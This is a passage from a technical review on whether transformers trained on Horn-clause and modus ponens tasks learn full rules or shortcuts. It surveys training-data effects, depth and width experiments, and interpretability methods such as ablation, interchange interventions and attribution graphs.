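A network can have enough capacity for a full rule and still never learn it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that reduce the model's error on training examples. Each example contributes to these changes in proportion to the model's remaining error on it. For a yes-or-no question with the usual training loss, this error is 1 − p at the output, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The error is about 0.5 while the model is guessing. If a shortcut raises p to 0.99, the error falls to 0.01, and that example barely moves the model from the shortcut to the rule. Only the examples on which the shortcut fails still change the weights much, and the training data may contain few of them.

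If a network learns only part of a rule because of its training, it must have been able to represent the full rule, and a network of the same size should learn more of the rule with better training.

### Enough room, but the wrong rule

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested whether BERT, an early Google language model whose layers read text in both directions, had learned the full rule. Their Horn-clause problems are written in very simple English. One fact might be "Alice is happy", and the rules and the question use other adjectives from a list of 150. Each rule has one to three conditions, and solving a problem takes up to six steps.

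"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" first sets BERT's weights by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and question, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, using the same weights each time. The paper proves that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem of this kind that takes at most n − 2 steps. The hand-built version of the standard 12-layer model solved all problems of up to ten steps using only a small proportion of its weights.

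They then trained BERT in the usual way, on problems from two generators. The rule-priority generator picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The label-priority generator decides at random which statements are true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce any problem in the set, so a model that learns the rule from one should also solve problems from the other. The table gives percent accuracy by number of steps.

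| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem. BERT then scored at least 95.6% on the mixture at every depth, but only 55.2% on six-step problems from a modified label-priority generator that allows more alternative proofs.

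Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to statistical features, simple properties of a problem that help predict its answer. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is more often yes when there are more rules. Among rule-priority problems, the answer was yes for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The exact relationship depends on how the problems are generated, so a model that relies on it makes mistakes when the generator changes.

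To test this, the researchers discarded rule-priority problems until the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least for problems with up to 80 rules. On these balanced problems, the original model's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They attribute the drop to the model's counting rules, but the balanced problems may also be slightly harder. Even a model trained on balanced problems scored lower on them (94.4%) than on ordinary rule-priority problems (97.0%).

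The better evidence is that balanced training data improved accuracy on six-step label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The network and the number of training examples were the same, so the improvement must have come from the choice of examples.

A score of 68.1% is still poor, and Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody could remove all the other features. If 97.5% of the problems with a certain combination of features are provable, a researcher who wants half of them to be unprovable without shrinking the dataset has to generate 0.5 / 0.025 = 20 times as many problems and throw most of them away. In their data, balancing the problems that had one particular number of facts took 5.5 times as many problems. Balancing for a measure of average rule length as well raised this to 20 times, and adding the number of rules raised it to 56.

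This argument applies to filtering random problems, but researchers can also construct problems in which the features are of little use, as Vompa and Tammet did.

### Why training finds some skills first

Shortcuts are often easier to learn than the full rule because they predict the answer on their own, while the rule's steps are useful only in combination. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Shattered Compositionality*, using small transformers that learned to add four numbers of up to three digits, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740.

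People start with the units because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. The transformers learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. Writing the answers backwards, with the units digit first, didn't change this order and slowed learning overall.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the digits of one of the four numbers, and e₀, e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the digits of the total, from left to right. They prove that

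I(a₁, e₀) > 0, but I(aᵢ, eⱼ) = 0 for j > 0

When four numbers are added, a large hundreds digit in one of them makes a large thousands digit in the total more likely. But knowing only one number's units digit doesn't help predict the total's units digit, because the other three numbers are random and make every final digit equally likely.

The units digits become useful to the model only once it has begun to represent carries. For example, if the four units digits produce a carry of 3, they add up to between 30 and 36. If one of them is a 3, the others must all be 9s, and the total ends in 0. On this account, a transformer learns from the strongest signal first, and each skill it learns lets it use the signal for another. The measurements fit this account, since the information in the model's predictions rose one digit at a time, alongside sharp drops in its error.

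Two further experiments tested whether later skills depend on earlier ones. In the first, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit. The model then failed to learn the lower digits, and most of its error rates stayed near the 90% expected from guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Random answers might have disrupted training generally, so in the second experiment the researchers kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the training loss. Error rates on the three lower digits again stayed near 90%. The network had the same capacity as before and fewer digits to learn, so limited capacity is a poor explanation for the failure.

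An unusual learning order doesn't by itself leave a rule partial, and the addition models later learned the lower digits. Problems arise when a model learns several skills in parallel and they conflict. In a task that required comparing two four-digit numbers, models first learned to compare the thousands digits, then temporarily got worse at this while learning when to answer "equal".

Sorting produced more distinctive errors. The correct procedure compares the lengths of the numbers first, and compares individual digits only if the lengths are equal. The models learned to judge length early, then learned to rank the digits in all four places at once. They sometimes mixed up parts of different numbers, because each partial skill produces a plausible digit but nothing keeps the digits of one number together. Such an error would turn 4661 and 4725 into 4665 and 4721, with the last digits swapped.

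Zhao and colleagues report similar behaviour in larger models, in pre-trained models and in models that write out their working, and conclude that making models larger doesn't fix it by itself. Their controlled tasks are all arithmetic, but the signals in Horn-clause problems are uneven in the same way, because the number of rules predicts the answer by itself, while the presence of a particular fact matters mainly in combination with the rules that use it.

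### One rule, with more heads or more layers

Pirozelli and Cozman varied the network instead of the data. Their task, described earlier, uses strings of letters and only one rule, modus ponens. On two-step problems, single-layer models did better with more attention heads and needed 48 to exceed 99% accuracy. Models with two to six layers needed no more than six heads, and the few training runs that failed were all of two-layer models.

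The single-layer result looks like a capacity limit, but the limit may not be on total key dimension. In the standard BERT design, which these models follow, the heads share a fixed width of 768. If they did here too, 48 heads would have had 16 dimensions each, the same total as one head. The benefit would then have come from making more separate selections, which fits Adler's argument for many narrow heads.

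The multi-layer models had many more weights than they needed. When the researchers permanently set a few more randomly chosen weights to zero after each pass through the data, the models still reached near-perfect accuracy with an average of 4.4% of their weights left.

In one of these models, which had three layers and one head per layer, the first layer always attended to the third rule in the string, whatever that rule was. Four of the six rules matter to the answer, so the third rule is a useful starting point two-thirds of the time. Later layers attended to connected rules, sometimes forwards along the chain and sometimes backwards. When the third rule was irrelevant, following these connections didn't help, but the model still answered correctly. It must therefore have had another method that the attention patterns didn't reveal.

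Pirozelli and Cozman suggest that their models may have failed on three-step problems because they had too few neurons to store all the valid combinations of rules. A step-by-step method doesn't need to store these combinations. Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that a six-layer BERT has enough layers for four steps, even with rules that have several conditions. The theorem covers a task that presents its rules differently, so it doesn't prove that Pirozelli and Cozman's models could have solved three-step problems. But it suggests that training led them to a method that needed far more space than the rule itself.

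### Changing the training without adding weights

Vompa and Tammet varied both the training and the network, so their experiments are the most useful for separating the two explanations. They trained small transformers on rule-priority problems with up to 30 statements and six steps, then tested them on label-priority problems. The main model had eight layers, 256-dimensional vectors and four heads per layer. Labels in the input marked each token as part of a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the question, so the models didn't have to learn to parse the problems.

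They made three changes that added no layers and no width:

- **Paired problems.** Each training problem came with a near-copy that had the opposite answer. To make a provable statement unprovable, a program removed rules or facts until no proof was left, and usually added a similar but useless one for each removal. To make an unprovable statement provable, it added a rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion.
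- **No mask within the problem.** As described earlier, the researchers removed the causal mask within the problem statement.
- **A second task.** The model learned to write out a derivation as well as to answer directly, which the researchers call a corrective objective. It couldn't see the derivation when it gave the direct answer, so any benefit had to come through the weights that the two tasks shared.

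The pairs make shortcuts expensive. Suppose a model scores a problem by multiplying its surface features, such as the number of rules, by a list of weights w and adding up the results. If the features of two paired problems differ by Δφ, the model can only separate their scores by a margin ε if

‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Halving the difference between the two problems doubles the size of the weights the model needs, and weight decay penalises large weights. The pairs reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation of 0.43 with mentions of the queried statement, described earlier, fell to 0.08. More complicated shortcuts could survive, because a low correlation doesn't rule out using several features together.

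The table shows percent accuracy on direct answers. All eight versions have the same number of layers and the same width, and none has an MLP. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Changes | Rule-priority (as in training) | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| Pairs | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| No mask | 89.2 | 56.8 |
| Second task | 92.6 | 66.3 |
| Pairs, no mask | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Pairs, second task | 93.0 | 77.7 |
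| No mask, second task | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| All three | 98.4 | 85.7 |

The unchanged model failed as BERT did, scoring well on familiar problems but little better than guessing on the others. With all three changes, a network of the same size reached 85.7% on label-priority problems, so a shortage of weights can't explain most of the original failure. Adding MLPs gave the models more weights but didn't clearly help. Averaged over all versions, it changed accuracy on label-priority problems by −2.4 points (±5.7).

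The changes also depended on each other, and removing shortcuts helped only when something else made the real rule easier to find. Separately, the changes raised label-priority accuracy by 1.4, 0 and 9.5 points, a total of 10.9, but together they raised it by 28.9. Used alone, pairs lowered accuracy on the training distribution from 87.9% to 55.7%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies entirely on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from when they are removed.

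Individual runs varied, so small differences in the table may not mean much. Over three runs, models with the second task and no mask averaged 76.9% (±5.8) on label-priority problems without pairs and 85.2% (±0.7) with them. The increase in training data doesn't explain this improvement. Adding the pairs doubled the amount of data, but the average was still 85.1% when the researchers halved the number of original problems to compensate.

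Applying weight decay to the parameters of the normalisation layers made an even bigger difference. The researchers normally did this, although it isn't standard practice. Without it, models that had scored above 97% on rule-priority problems dropped to between 49% and 54%. Someone who had tried only the standard setting might have concluded that the network was too small for the task.

Much larger models can also fail when they answer without writing out the steps. Vompa and Tammet gave label-priority problems to open models with about 30 billion parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as their own. When these models answered directly, accuracy fell to chance on problems of two or more steps. With written steps, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 stayed above 90%. The comparison is uneven because the larger models had no special training on the task, but it shows that having many parameters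 doesn't guarantee that a model can apply the rule without writing it out.

### Depth, width and what a head has to keep apart

Vompa and Tammet also kept all three changes and varied the size of the network. Each layer had four heads, with a total key dimension equal to the width of the vectors. The table shows direct accuracy, in percent, on five-step rule-priority problems.

| Layers | Conditions per rule | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
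|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 83 | 84 | 73 |
| 2 | 3 | 59 | 60 | 54 |
| 4 | 1 | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| 4 | 3 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 8 | 1 | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| 8 | 3 | 85 | 90 | 91 |

Adding layers usually helped much more than adding width, and the gains from width were statistically significant only in the four-layer models. If Adler's bound gives the right scaling, a layer four times as wide can store about 16 times as many relations. These results therefore count against a shortage of storage here, though the task hardly tests storage because the rules are in the prompt and the model has only 150 statements to tell apart.

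To explain why width helped only some models, Vompa and Tammet distinguish two methods. In forward chaining, each layer can carry out one step, so five steps need at least five layers. Rule synthesis instead combines rules before applying them to the facts. "If A, then B" and "if B, then C" become "if A, then C", and the next round can join two of these longer rules. The number of steps a rule covers can double each round, so three rounds are enough for up to eight steps.

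Rule synthesis needs fewer layers, but the combined rules get longer when the original rules have several conditions. "If A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E" combine into "if A, B and D, then E". After a few rounds, a head may have to track many conditions at once.

A result from signal processing, called sparse recovery, gives an idea of how much width this takes. Suppose there are n possible features, of which s are active at any one time, and the model has to work out which ones from a vector m numbers long. The length it needs is at least of the order of

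m ≈ s × log(n / s)

The logarithm of the number of ways to choose s features out of n is roughly s × log(n / s). With 150 features, going from 3 active features to 12 multiplies the requirement by 2.6. If the model has to read the features with simple weighted sums, a stricter worst-case condition applies, with s² / log s in place of the first s, and the same change multiplies the requirement by 4.6. When one head does the retrieval, m corresponds to the width of the head. Unlike Adler's bound, this condition counts the features that a head has to distinguish at once.

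With forward chaining, s depends on the number of conditions in a single rule, which is at most three here, so widening the heads should stop helping once they are wide enough. With rule synthesis, s can keep growing, so wider heads should continue to help, especially when the rules have several conditions.

The results partly agree. Width helped the four-layer models, which are too shallow for five rounds of forward chaining, more with three-condition rules (9 points) than with one-condition rules (5 points). But one-condition rules don't get longer when a model combines them, so growth in s can't explain the 5-point gain. And the eight-layer models gained 6 points on three-condition rules, though three runs may be too few to confirm that effect. Vompa and Tammet present sparse recovery as an analogy, not a proven limit on transformers.

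They found some support for the two methods by checking how early an eight-layer model's answer became readable from its activations. With one-condition rules, the number of layers this took grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, as rule synthesis predicts. With three-condition rules, it matched the number of steps, as forward chaining predicts. A single network may therefore use different methods for rules of different shapes. (Networks can also learn different rules from the same data, which the next section covers.)

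### When a bigger network helps

Vompa and Tammet almost eliminated the remaining failures by increasing the network from 8 layers to 128. On label-priority problems no deeper than those in training, direct answers became about as accurate as answers with written steps. Written steps were still better on deeper problems.

Eight layers should have been enough to hold the rule, since six rounds of forward chaining need only about six layers, and the hand-built BERT of Zhang and colleagues fits six steps into eight. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why so many more layers were necessary. The extra layers may let the network correct imprecise results, or they may make a good solution easier to find in training. A bigger network can therefore do better even if the smaller one had room for the rule, so an improvement after adding key dimension would not be clear evidence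 that capacity was the limit.

However, better training can't make up for too few layers. On four-step rule-priority problems, the second task raised accuracy from 64% to 69% in two-layer models and from 69% to 86% in four-layer models. This fits the depth limit discussed earlier, since a model has to be able to carry out the steps before it can benefit much from examples of them.

A network's design can also help without adding capacity. Vompa and Tammet trained a model that applied a single layer eight times. With MLPs, it beat an ordinary eight-layer model by 6.8 points (±3.5) on label-priority problems, despite having about an eighth as many layer weights. As with the looped models discussed earlier, sharing weights may steer training towards a step that works at any point in a chain.

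For Horn clauses, the training data and task largely determine whether a model learns shortcuts or something closer to the rule, and the number of layers limits how many reasoning steps it can take. Better training helps only if the network is deep enough to use it. The evidence for an effect of key width is much weaker and comes mainly from networks too shallow for forward chaining. But none of these experiments required a layer to store thousands of relations while applying a rule, so they could easily have missed the storage limit that Adler describes.

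## Interpretability methods that can tell one rule from many partial ones

To tell one general rule from many partial ones, researchers can check whether the same attention heads and neurons apply modus ponens to statements about lamps, bridges and whales. This check isn't conclusive by itself, because different components can carry out the same computation, and a shared component can still fail on some cases.

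Six methods bear on this question.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Suggests one rule | Suggests a patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Activations, with labels such as "condition holds" | A classifier that predicts the label | It works on new subjects | It works only on its training subjects |
| Ablation | A component to remove | The loss of accuracy | Similar losses on all cases | Losses on some cases only |
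| Activation patching | Pairs of prompts with one difference | The effect of copying each activation | The same components matter in all pairs | Different components matter in different pairs |
| Interchange interventions | Pairs of prompts and an explicit rule | How often the rule predicts the effect of a swap | One explicit rule fits all cases | Different cases need different rules |
| Attribution graphs | A prompt and an interpretable stand-in for the model | A map of the features behind the answer | Similar maps for all subjects | Little overlap between maps |
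| Key-query decomposition | A head and the features at two positions | The pairs of features that attract attention | Pairs that depend only on logical form | Pairs tied to particular subjects |

Probing is the simplest of these methods, but it shows only that information is present. A classifier may detect from a model's activations that the battery is full even if no later layer uses that fact. Ablation and patching change the computation, so they can show whether a component affects the answer. As with accuracy, researchers have to report these effects separately for each group of cases, because an average may hide an attention head that matters only for lamps.

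### Reading validity from one head

Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, looked for single attention heads that separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. Their main problems use made-up categories, as in "every rompus is a wumpus", followed by a statement to judge true or false. For each head, they calculate

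QK-score = q_answer · k_statement

where q_answer is the query at the word "true" or "false" and k_statement is the key at the end of the statement. Whichever word scores higher counts as the head's answer. They picked the best head using 600 problems with known answers, then tested it on new problems. The table compares its accuracy with that of the model's own answers, in percent.

| Model | Rules | Steps | Best head | Model's answer |
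|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Modus ponens | 1 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Modus ponens | 5 | 93.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Six rules | 5 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Modus ponens | 1 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Modus ponens | 5 | 99.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Six rules | 5 | 81.0 | 77.1 |

On five-step problems, the best head was often right when the model was wrong. The model may therefore sometimes work out whether the conclusion follows and still give the wrong answer. The comparison favours the head somewhat, since the researchers used 600 solved problems to choose it and gave the model no examples.

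These scores don't show that the models have one rule. The researchers chose the best head separately for each number of steps and each set of rules, so the high scores could come from different heads.

Tests on other datasets are more informative. One head from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 67.4% on two-step problems about people and their traits, where the model scored 49.7%. On a third dataset, the same head scored between 51% and 54%, close to chance. A head from Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 71% and 80% on the problems about people but only 24.5% on one-step problems from the third dataset, so it usually favoured the wrong answer there. The prompts in the third dataset use "yes" and "no" as answers instead of "true" and "false", which may explain the reversal. But a head that tracked validity itself shouldn't depend on which pair of answer words the prompt uses.

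Tulchinskii and colleagues also removed the ten best heads from Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on one-step modus ponens fell from 86.3% to 81.4%, compared with 84.7% (±2.1) after removing ten random heads. On one-step problems with all six rules, removing the best heads raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.8%. The QK-score can find heads from which validity can be read, but there is little evidence that the models depend on them.

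### Swapping the middle of an inference

An interchange intervention tests whether a model follows an explicit rule. Researchers write the rule as a small program with named intermediate steps and match each step to a part of the network. They then swap the value of a step between two inputs, in both the program and the network, and compare the results. They are testing for *causal abstraction*, which means that the program correctly describes the network at a simpler level.

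Suppose the program contains the earlier rules that the motor needs the switch and the battery, and that the alarm needs the motor and the open door. In the table, "no" means the conclusion doesn't follow.

| | Switch on | Battery full | Door open | Motor runs | Alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Prompt B | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| A, with the motor value from B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

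The researchers run the network on prompt B and save the activation that they think represents "the motor runs". They then paste it in while running the network on prompt A. If the network uses that activation as the program does, it should combine the running motor from B with the open door from A and answer that the alarm sounds. Neither prompt gives that answer by itself, so the swap can't have worked by carrying over B's final answer.

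The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that this equals ordinary accuracy if every swap uses the same input twice. It is a harder test when the inputs differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that computes "and" correctly for all four possible inputs but matches the program on only 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%.

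A high score can also mean very little. The alarm example has eight possible prompts and 64 ordered pairs of prompts. Swapping the motor value should change the answer in only 12 of those pairs, so a network unaffected by the swap would still score 52 out of 64, also 81.25%. Only three pairs should produce an answer that differs from both prompts' own answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the score for those three pairs separately.

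To distinguish one rule from many partial ones, researchers can swap activations between prompts that have the same logical form but different subjects. One prompt could be about a motor, and the other about a river, a dam and a flooded field. If the activation for "the field floods" works in place of the one for "the motor runs", later layers must be responding to something the two subjects share. If swaps work only within each subject, the model may have separate mechanisms, or one mechanism that encodes the two subjects differently.

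This test requires separating the signal that a condition holds from the information about what the condition is, but the two may share neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) handles variables spread over many neurons with a method called distributed alignment search. A training procedure looks for a set of directions in the activations that behaves like the variable, and researchers swap only the values along those directions. Because the procedure learns the directions from examples of successful swaps, a convincing test would use subjects that weren't among those examples.

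Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measured whether a network applies one rule or several. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", which have 64 possible inputs. One candidate program evaluates the expression from the inside out, and another first rewrites it using De Morgan's laws, so that this example becomes "X or not Y". The researchers broke both programs into steps, then assigned each input to a step for which swapping in the network's activations from another input produced the output that the program predicted.

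At layer 10, no single step explained more than half of the inputs perfectly, while some combinations of steps explained 75% or 88%. The network may be using a patchwork of procedures, or it may be running one procedure and be further along on some inputs than on others. Several of the combinations join an earlier step with a later one, which fits the second, simpler explanation. A combination also has more freedom to fit the data than a single candidate does. When the researchers required a score of only 80%, every candidate explained every input, so that threshold couldn't distinguish between them.

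The same paper trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. Up to layer 4, the network represented the numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added them all. Between those layers, swapping a partial sum worked for some inputs but not others. X + Y described the network better than the other two partial sums did, probably because causal masking prevents the position of Y from using Z. A researcher who tested only one layer might mistake a gradual computation for a collection of different rules.

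### Following features through the network

Unlike interchange interventions, attribution graphs don't require a candidate rule, so researchers can use them to look for mechanisms they haven't thought of. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train the kind of replacement for a model's MLPs that Anthropic used to study addition in Claude. Only a few of the replacement's units, called features, are active at once. The researchers then draw a graph for a given prompt, in which the nodes are active features and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another.

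Researchers could compare graphs for several modus ponens prompts to check whether the same features lead to the answer each time. But the replacement model may introduce differences that aren't in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Larger replacement models had even more specific features. Using a larger replacement model could therefore make the original model appear to rely on more partial rules, even though the original hasn't changed.

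Specific features can also take over cases from general ones and leave holes in them. The paper's example is a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Such a feature looks just like a partial rule, but the gap may exist only in the replacement. Researchers often deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which depends on their own judgement of what belongs together. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) similarly criticises labelling features by looking at examples as subjective and often incomplete or inaccurate.

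Replacements also capture only part of the computation. The largest one for a small 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. The set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure. To draw a graph for a prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, but the two models can still compute that output in different ways. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (about 0.8 out of 1) but diverged in later layers.

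The original graphs also treated attention as fixed. They could show that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head had selected that word, which is often the main question when a model applies a rule. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap by breaking attention scores into pairs of features. If the vector at the query position is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the vector at the key position is a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the score is

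Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ)

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. Each term is the contribution of one pair, so researchers can list the pairs that attracted the head's attention. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph.

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others responded when they didn't. The model didn't seem to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' inputs switched their attention and changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads played similar roles when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23.

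Whether this counts as one mechanism depends on the level of description. The same heads handle fruit and sums, but they use different pairs of features. "Banana" with "yellow" is one learned relation, and "5" with "numbers five apart" is another. The heads could therefore work across many subjects and still fail wherever a relation is missing. Kamath and colleagues also found that the key-query weights of the heads for correct statements tend to give positive scores to similar features, which suggests some general matching. For modus ponens, researchers would want to know whether the important pairs represent logical roles, such as a condition and the fact that meets it, or specific subjects, such as switches and lamps.

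Attention depends on how a position's score compares with the scores of others, but the decomposition doesn't automatically find the pairs that make other positions score lower. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) offers another way to identify the features that cause a head to attend to a token. All such explanations start from particular prompts, so a claim about every case of a rule needs explanations from many prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining what a head does over a much wider range of text.

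### When a component gives the wrong impression

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that attention patterns can reveal almost nothing about the task a model performs. They study balanced brackets of several types, where "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" isn't. The natural way to predict the next closing bracket is to find the most recent bracket still open, so we might expect an attention head to attend to that one.

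Their main theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. To predict perfectly at any length, such a model mainly has to satisfy a balance condition, which requires the effects of a matched pair of brackets to cancel out. Adding "()" to a text doesn't change which brackets are still open, but if each pair left a small effect behind, enough pairs would eventually outweigh the rest of the text.

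Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that spreads attention evenly over every earlier bracket. If there is only one type of bracket, and an opening bracket has the value 1 and a closing bracket has the value −1, this pattern gives the average of those values. The average for "(()" is 1/3, and a positive average means that a bracket is still open. The attention pattern itself shows no sign of this rule. In experiments, trained models that were at least 97% accurate also had very different attention patterns, which usually didn't match the expected one.

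Another theorem in the paper extends the warning to individual weight matrices. Removing some weights from a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can leave a close approximation of any given smaller transformer. A single part can therefore look much the same in networks that do different things. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine parts in isolation. They don't conclude that interpretability is impossible, and they say their criticism doesn't contradict work that traces whole circuits.

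A different weakness of ablation is that other components may take over from the one researchers remove. Kamath and colleagues encountered this in a task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had to repeat the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". To stop the model from repeating the name, they had to interfere with 3% to 10% of all attention heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that later heads had been compensating. The redundancy in Tang and colleagues' binding circuit had a similar effect.

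Backup components can make one general rule look like several partial ones. Suppose one attention head finds the right fact for every subject, and a backup head can replace it only when the subject is familiar. Removing the main head would hurt accuracy only on unfamiliar subjects, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head is used only for those. Freezing the other heads, or removing several at once, would help reveal the mistake.

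### Predicting which rule a model has learned

If researchers know which rule a model uses, they should be able to predict what it will do on new kinds of input. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of round brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all of the training data. One says that a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules disagree on "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket, but whose third bracket closes nothing. The researchers left all such strings out of training and used them as the test.

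Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, the models fell into groups that mostly followed one rule or the other. Single-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either. Among models with the same design, the random starting weights and the order of the training examples affected the outcome.

A third group of models had a partial rule that ordinary testing would not have revealed. On the new strings, they answered true if the first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the false ones. All had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they saw.

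The researchers tried to predict which rule a model would follow by looking for heads that track nesting depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In a properly nested string, this number never falls below zero. Some heads attended more to brackets at negative depth, which indicates a nesting error. Others attended to brackets whose depth had the same sign as the last bracket's. Models with either kind of head on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings, even after the researchers accounted for the models' training settings.

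Ablation didn't confirm that both kinds of head carry out the rule. The researchers replaced all attention in each model with uniform attention over earlier positions. In models whose heads detected negative depth on the new strings, accuracy on those strings fell, as expected if the heads support the nesting rule. In models with the sign-matching heads, accuracy rose, so the models' original attention had apparently been lowering it. The evidence about particular heads is indirect, because the experiment changed every head at once.

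On familiar strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average. Its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits work on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. If so, an ablation that does little damage on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a component is unimportant to a rule.

A quarter of the sign-matching heads also changed roles on the new strings, becoming detectors of negative depth. Finding the same head active in two groups of cases therefore doesn't show that it does the same job in both.

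These predictions are statistical and require comparing hundreds of models, which would be too expensive with large language models. The method also requires a good guess about what to look for, such as nesting depth. For inference rules, a comparable study would train many small models on data that fit both modus ponens and a shortcut. It would then check whether some feature of their attention heads predicts which one they apply when the two give different answers.

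### Testing the methods on a known rule

Researchers rarely know whether a trained model uses one rule or many partial ones, so they can't easily check what an interpretability method finds. A compiled transformer avoids this problem because its weights come from a program that someone wrote. In 2024, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues introduced ALTA, a programming language with a compiler that converts programs into transformer weights. ALTA programs can repeat a step in a loop, as forward chaining does, and the compiled transformer runs the loop by applying the same layer repeatedly.

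Researchers could compile two programs into transformers, one that applies modus ponens to any symbols and another that has a separate entry for each subject but omits a few subjects. Both models would give the same answers on a test without the omitted subjects. Someone who didn't know which model was which could then try each method from the table on both. If a method can't distinguish these two models, its results on a trained model are weak evidence.

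Zhang and colleagues built a BERT by hand and know which layer carries out each round of forward chaining, so their model could serve as another test case. An interchange intervention on it should succeed for every intermediate conclusion. If it fails, the researchers running the test have matched the program to the network incorrectly, and the failure is not evidence of a flaw in the network's reasoning.

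Compiled models are easier to interpret than trained ones because a compiler can give every variable its own dimensions and need not create backup heads or leftover shortcuts. Passing this test is therefore only a minimum requirement. Researchers could make the test harder by adding duplicate heads or compressing the variables into overlapping directions, then check at what point each method starts to misclassify one rule as many.

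## An experiment that would test the capacity explanation

No experiment described so far makes a network store thousands of relations while it applies rules. Adler varied the number of stored relations in tasks without multi-step deduction. Vompa and Tammet tested deduction without stored relations, and they widened the keys and the word vectors together, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. The experiment below is this reference's own proposal. It combines the two set-ups and has no results yet.

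### The task

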